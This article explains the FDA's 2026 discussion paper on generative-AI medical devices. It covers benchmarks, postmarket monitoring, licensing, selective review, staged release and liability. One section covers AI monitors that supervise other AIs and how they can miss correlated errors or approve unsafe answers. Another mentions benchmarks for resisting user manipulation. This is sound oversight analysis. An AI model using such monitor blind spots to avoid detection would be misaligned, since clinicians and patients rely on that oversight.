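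On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt the ideas in it.

The paper sorts a device's functions by risk along two axes: how independently the function acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions on the independence axis.

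| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone to act | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
| Gives information that directs someone to act | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a health professional's supervision | Prescribing a drug while a clinician supervises |
| Acts fully autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics alone for confirmed strep throat |

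Autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke is much riskier than autonomously prescribing antibiotics for strep throat. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is also high-risk, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The FDA would judge a chatbot over a whole conversation, because a chatbot that starts with general information may end up telling the patient what to do.

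Neither axis measures how a device changes, so a locked system and one that retrains every night could have the same position on both. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* points out that the discussion paper doesn't mention the agency's earlier distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. The discussion paper deals with change separately, through testing and monitoring.

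### An exam that each version can retake

The FDA is considering testing generative AI devices somewhat the way doctors are tested. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that developers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but generative AI may have too many possible ones for that. The device would instead be tested on a set of *benchmarks*, standard tests of the abilities it needs. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

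| Group | What the benchmarks would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies without sending everyone to hospital; staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to manipulate it; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge of guidelines and drug interactions; gathering information; calculating doses; communicating clearly |
| Generalisability | Giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question; working equally well for different groups of patients |
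| Agentic ability | Planning safely, noticing errors in other tools and stopping for a person before an irreversible step |

A company would use only the tests that suit its device and set the passing scores beforehand. The tests would apply to the finished device, not just to the *foundation model*, the general-purpose AI the device is built on. Experts independent of both the company and the model's developer would grade the answers.

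Where there is no single right answer, the device might have to match the consensus of a panel of clinicians or perform as well as a median clinician. According to Digital Health Insights, it is unclear how the "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability. The standard also doesn't account for scale, since a device with a median doctor's bad habits would repeat them at every hospital that uses it.

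The benchmarks would come with *clinical confirmation*, evidence from real or realistic care. The FDA describes five forms:

- In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on information from earlier patients.
- In shadow deployment, the device runs silently on current patients.
- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play the patients.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing whose work it is.
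- In a prospective study, researchers follow patients from the start, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The first three can reveal mistakes before they reach a patient, but only a study in which the device affects care can show whether patients do better. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study for every device.

The benchmarks could also be used to supervise updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the original scores would serve as a baseline. After changing the model, its prompts or its safeguards, the company would rerun the tests and compare the new scores with the baseline. Depending on the change, it might only have to document the result, or it might need the FDA's permission before release. PCCPs could cover some changes, although companies may struggle to describe changes to generative AI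 in advance. Like any reused test set, the benchmarks would also need fresh questions.

A device's maker doesn't always control updates, because another company may supply the foundation model over the internet and change it without warning. Innolitics has proposed running the same test every night to detect such changes. A nightly test is cheap and could reveal a changed model within a day, but it wouldn't reveal a change in patients, because the test cases stay the same.

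The FDA also asks whether the developers of foundation models would give it confidential files on their models, including promises to announce updates. Companies that build on a model could then refer to its file in their own applications. Submitting the files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to submit them. A device maker could get more protection from a contract that lets it keep using one version until it has tested the next.

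### Less evidence before release and more afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring continues as the device and its patients change, and it can catch failures that nobody predicted. The point about versions is a good one, because if a company replaces its model every month, a trial of the original is soon weak evidence about the one patients are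 using.

But monitoring finds errors after they have reached patients. If a test of 300 patients finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1%. The same result in 3,000 patients would lower that limit to 0.1%. If the FDA allows a launch after the smaller test and 50,000 people use the device in its first year, as many as 500 could suffer a serious error, compared with 50 after the larger test.

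The FDA could reduce this risk by limiting the first release to 2,700 patients and having clinicians check every case. The company could start selling earlier, and the agency would still have evidence on 3,000 patients before wider use. At the same 1% limit, about 27 patients in the first release would face a serious error, and the clinicians could prevent some of the harm.

Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed postmarket data to fill some gaps in premarket evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, because if the FDA can't make a company monitor its device and withdraw a bad version, it would be giving up premarket evidence in return for the company's promise to do so.

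### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Bressman and colleagues have proposed licensing clinical AI, and so have Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in a 2026 JAMA article that the FDA's paper cites. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors should keep reviewing an AI that outperforms them, but under a licence the answer could depend on each system's record. According to the FDA's summary, which Eglovitch quotes, two such proposals combine training, exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

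Such a licence could work in stages:

1. The AI passes an exam on the tasks it will perform.
2. It works under supervision, with a clinician approving each decision.
3. If its record is good enough, the regulator lets it perform named tasks alone, and clinicians review a sample.
4. The licence expires after a fixed period. To renew it, the company submits new exam results and the system's record with patients.
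5. If errors increase, the regulator restores supervision, narrows the list of tasks or withdraws the licence.

Licensing would replace approval of each decision with approval of the system that makes the decisions. Its stages resemble those of Utah's pilot with Doctronic, but licenses would expire, and the regulator would have to review the system again for renewal even if nobody had complained.

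The comparison with doctors fails when the AI changes. A cardiologist who passed an exam in March is much the same doctor in April, but a company can replace its entire model overnight, and the new one may fail at something the old one could do. The licence should therefore apply only to a particular version. A new version would have to pass the exam and spend some time under supervision before it was given the same autonomy as the old one. If clinicians reviewed the first 250 patients after each monthly update, they would review 3,000 a year, a small number for a widely used system.

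Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a doctor. A doctor who can answer difficult questions about heart failure can almost certainly recognise a patient struggling to breathe. An AI may do extremely well on one test and badly on another that looks easier to a person, so its exam needs to include simple tasks that examiners would assume a doctor can do.

Withdrawing a model's licence would also be more disruptive than withdrawing a doctor's. When a board suspends a doctor, colleagues can usually see the patients. If a regulator suspended a model that 200 hospitals relied on, all of them would lose it on the same day. Hospitals would need an earlier version or enough trained staff to take over. Without either, the regulator might hesitate to act.

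In other ways, an AI is easier to license than a doctor. One exam covers every identical copy. The regulator can repeat it at any time and could test the AI on 10,000 cases a month, which no medical board could do with each of its doctors. The system can also record everything it does.

In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA authorises devices, so licensing AI would probably need new laws. According to Mondaq, even the FDA's exam-based approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

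### Sending only uncertain cases to a clinician

Under *selective review*, the AI handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a clinician. ChestLink already works this way, reporting only the X-rays it confidently classifies as normal.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors they see but also changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones. The AI's confidence predicts its errors fairly well, so the 200 cases with the lowest confidence contain 35 of the 50 errors.

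| Which cases the clinician reviews | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 39 |
| The 200 least certain | 200 | 32 |
| After an update makes the AI more confident | 100 | 43 |

Reviewing a fifth of the cases gives better results here than reviewing all of them, because the clinician sees fewer correct answers and so wrongly changes fewer of them. This advantage depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. If errors were spread evenly across cases, the 200 reviewed cases would contain only ten of them, and selective review would leave 48 wrong decisions.

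The last row shows how an update can weaken selective review without making the AI less accurate. The new version still makes 50 errors, but it is more confident and refers only 100 cases, which contain 15 of the errors. The other 35 reach patients without review. Comparing the two versions' accuracy alone would not reveal this, so each update needs a test of which cases it refers, and perhaps a new threshold.

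Selective review also skews the training data for the next version, since clinicians label only the cases where the AI had low confidence. Nobody corrects its high-confidence mistakes, so the next version can't learn from them. The hospital can fix this by also sending clinicians a random sample of high-confidence cases.

### What a sample can detect

A random sample can also show whether an update has made a system worse. Suppose an update doubles an AI's known error rate of 1%. Clinicians would have to review about 800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would expect eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

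If the error rate rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number of cases needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 800 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

The numbers in the table apply only if the hospital already knows the old error rate and its reviewers catch every error. If it has to estimate the rates of both versions, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,800 cases from each. If it knows the old rate but reviewers catch only half the errors, the same rise looks like one from 0.5% to 1%, and detecting it takes about 1,600 cases.

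Under Doctronic's agreement with Utah, physicians will eventually review 5% to 10% of renewals. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians reviewed 100, they would need eight months to collect 800 cases and more than six years to collect 8,000. The update would cause about 80 additional errors over either period. Reviewing half the renewals would reduce that number to about 16.

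Frequent updates make the problem worse. If the company released a new version every month, physicians would review only 100 of each version's decisions. If the initial error rate were 1%, they would have to set the alarm at four errors to keep false alarms below 5%, which would give them about a one in seven chance of noticing that a version had doubled the rate. The size of the sample can therefore limit how often a company should update, unless physicians review more cases after each release.

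Clinicians can find more errors in the same amount of time by concentrating on risky cases. If the overall error rate is 1% and 80% of errors occur in the riskiest fifth of cases, the error rate in that fifth is 4%, and about 190 reviews are enough to detect a rise to 8%. But an update may introduce errors in cases that used to be safe, so some of the reviewed cases still have to be chosen at random.

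### Using one AI to monitor another

An AI monitor could read every case and pass suspicious ones to a clinician. Hall Render reports that the FDA asks whether such "supervisory agents" could help with monitoring, and recognises that the agents would themselves need evaluation. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect an AI that grades a device's test answers to be as independent of the device's maker as a human expert.

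Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A monitor flags 40 of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct outputs, or about 300. Clinicians who read the roughly 340 flagged cases would find 40 errors, compared with three or four in the same number of randomly chosen cases.

Now suppose an update adds 100 errors of a kind that the monitor can't recognise, perhaps because both systems use the same foundation model.

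| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 100 | 200 |
| Errors the monitor flags | 40 | 40 |
| Errors expected in 800 random cases the monitor didn't flag | 5 | 13 |

The number of flagged errors stays the same even though the AI has become twice as dangerous, and only the clinicians' random sample reveals the change. AI monitors can therefore make human review far more productive, but they can't replace all of it.

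Developers should also test how many known errors the monitor catches, including errors planted for the purpose, because AI judges in earlier experiments approved most of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Innolitics has suggested having engineers and radiologists check an AI judge's work and requiring them to accept more than 95% of it. However, when only 1% of outputs are wrong, a monitor that approved everything could pass that test, since it would be right 99% of the time.

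### Releasing an update gradually

Developers of ordinary software often send a new version to a few users before everyone else, a practice called *staged release*. A hospital group could do the same with clinical AI, starting the new version at a few sites and extending it to others only if reviews went well. If reviews went badly, the group would restore the old version, which is called a *rollback*. With these methods, people supervise the update rather than individual decisions, and they don't have to predict every way it might fail.

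Staged release, in which a few hospitals receive a new version before the rest, is more informative when those hospitals are chosen at random. Volunteers may be the hospitals with the best staff, so their results may not hold elsewhere. With random selection, evaluators can compare patients treated under the new version with patients treated at the same time under the old one, although a few hospitals will rarely have enough patients to reveal a difference in deaths.

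Rolling back to an earlier version can't undo a treatment a patient has already received, so the hospital also needs a record of which version handled each case to find the patients affected. If an agent saves notes on its cases, the notes it made under the bad version may still influence its advice after the old model is restored. The old version may also be unavailable if an outside supplier has withdrawn the foundation model it was built on.

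### One update from start to finish

The methods can work together. Suppose 50 clinics use an AI to read patients' messages and decide whether each patient must be seen the same day. It handles 10,000 messages a week and is wrong about 3% of them. The company wants to retrain it.

1. **Collecting data.** Clinicians already decide the 1,000 least certain messages each week. For ten weeks, they also label 200 random messages a week from the rest, without seeing the AI's answers. The random messages give the new version a chance to learn from confident mistakes.
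2. **Training and testing.** Engineers train a new version on the first eight weeks of data and test it on the last two. They wrote down the passing scores beforehand, including separate scores for older patients and for people who write in a second language.
3. **Shadow deployment.** Both versions read the same messages for a week, but only the old one's answers count. The versions disagree on 400 of the 10,000. Clinicians judge those 400 without knowing which version gave which answer, and find the new version right in 240 and the old one in 160.
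4. **Weighing the errors.** The new version would make 80 fewer errors a week, but it would also make 160 errors that the old one avoids. Clinicians check how serious these are. They find that 20 would leave someone with urgent symptoms waiting, compared with 30 among the old version's 240, so the update passes.
5. **Getting permission.** If a PCCP covers the change, the company can go ahead. Otherwise, it may have to apply to the regulator.
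6. **Staged release.** Five randomly chosen clinics switch to the new version, which handles 1,000 messages in its first week. Its expected error rate is 2.2%. Clinicians review 350 random answers, enough for about an 80% chance of noticing if the true rate is twice that.
7. **Rollback or wider release.** If the clinicians find 13 or more errors, the company restores the old version and they recheck all 1,000 messages. If not, the new version goes to 25 clinics and then to all 50, and the weekly random sample continues.

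If the error rate doubled, the five clinics would have 22 more errors than expected in that first week, compared with 220 more if the release had gone to all 50.

In the shadow test, clinicians can skip the 9,600 messages on which the two versions agree, because the versions can differ in accuracy only where their answers differ. Clinicians still need the random sample to learn the overall error rate, since the versions may both be wrong about the same message.

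In all, clinicians check 2,750 messages they wouldn't otherwise have read, out of about 120,000 that patients send over the 12 weeks. The labels are still only clinicians' opinions. If the company wanted to learn from what happened to patients, the AI's decisions would affect the results, and the company might have to withhold the AI from some patients at random.

### Who should be responsible for monitoring

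The FDA also asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to place most of the responsibility for safety and performance on developers, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

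A developer is well placed to monitor a clinical AI system because it can pool results from every hospital and knows when it has changed the model. But a hospital is more likely to know what happened to the patient. Hospitals could therefore report errors and outcomes, and the developer would have to combine the reports and act on them. An outside body should also have access to the data, since a company loses money when it withdraws its own product.

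Liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm, is separate from responsibility for monitoring. The American Medical Association has proposed a liability framework that calls for clear accountability. Developers would have a reason to test updates carefully if they were liable when their AI acts alone, as IDx agreed to be for its eye test.

Liability works best when someone can trace the injury to the AI. If an update causes only a few extra deaths at each hospital, people are unlikely to connect the deaths with the update or sue, so liability can't replace monitoring. A court would also need a record of which version made the decision and what the clinician saw.

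### Responses from doctors, hospitals and business

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they offered competing advice. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that supports responsible innovation. But in June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which, the AMA says, AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

A resolution submitted for the same meeting (AMA, 2026) goes further and would have the association draft model laws to keep AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". These laws would block the final stage of the licensing proposals even for an AI that had passed every earlier stage. They would protect patients from a premature licence, but also physicians from competition, and the resolution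 sets no level of evidence at which an AI could qualify for an independent licence.

The American Hospital Association sees gaps in how the FDA monitors AI devices once they are in use, according to 24x7. The association describes AI tools as "continually updating", but most authorised devices are locked. Its concern still applies to locked devices, because their models can drift.

Business groups worry more about unclear rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for objective criteria and examples so that two reviewers would place the same device in the same position. It also warns against sharp boundaries between categories. If a small change in wording moved a device into a much stricter category, companies might design around the boundary instead of reducing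 the risk.

The Chamber favours testing whether a device can do particular tasks over testing whether it is "competent", a word that suggests general ability. This is sensible and would help with updates, because a company could repeat a test of whether its AI recognises a stroke, and engineers would know what to fix if the score dropped. A single grade for competence could stay the same while one ability improved and another got worse.

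The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that the risk depends on whether someone qualified checks the output before it affects care. But many patients will use these tools because they have nobody qualified to ask, and patients are less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer.

Comments from organisations are weak evidence of what patients would accept. A survey could find out, but the answers would depend heavily on its wording. Patients who are asked whether they would trust an AI instead of their doctor may picture losing a doctor they like. They could answer differently if the alternative were a three-month wait. A useful survey would also have separate questions about an AI that acts without review and one that changes without review, since a patient might accept an unreviewed renewal of a familiar drug but still want someone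 to test every update to the AI.

### What the FDA may do next

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. He expects broad guidance on generative AI and narrower documents on difficult subjects.

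According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years. The law firm cites the precedent of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which took more than five years to go from a discussion paper to final guidance. But the FDA authorised the first PCCP long before that guidance existed, so it could also make its first decisions on how generative AI is allowed to change when it authorises a particular device.
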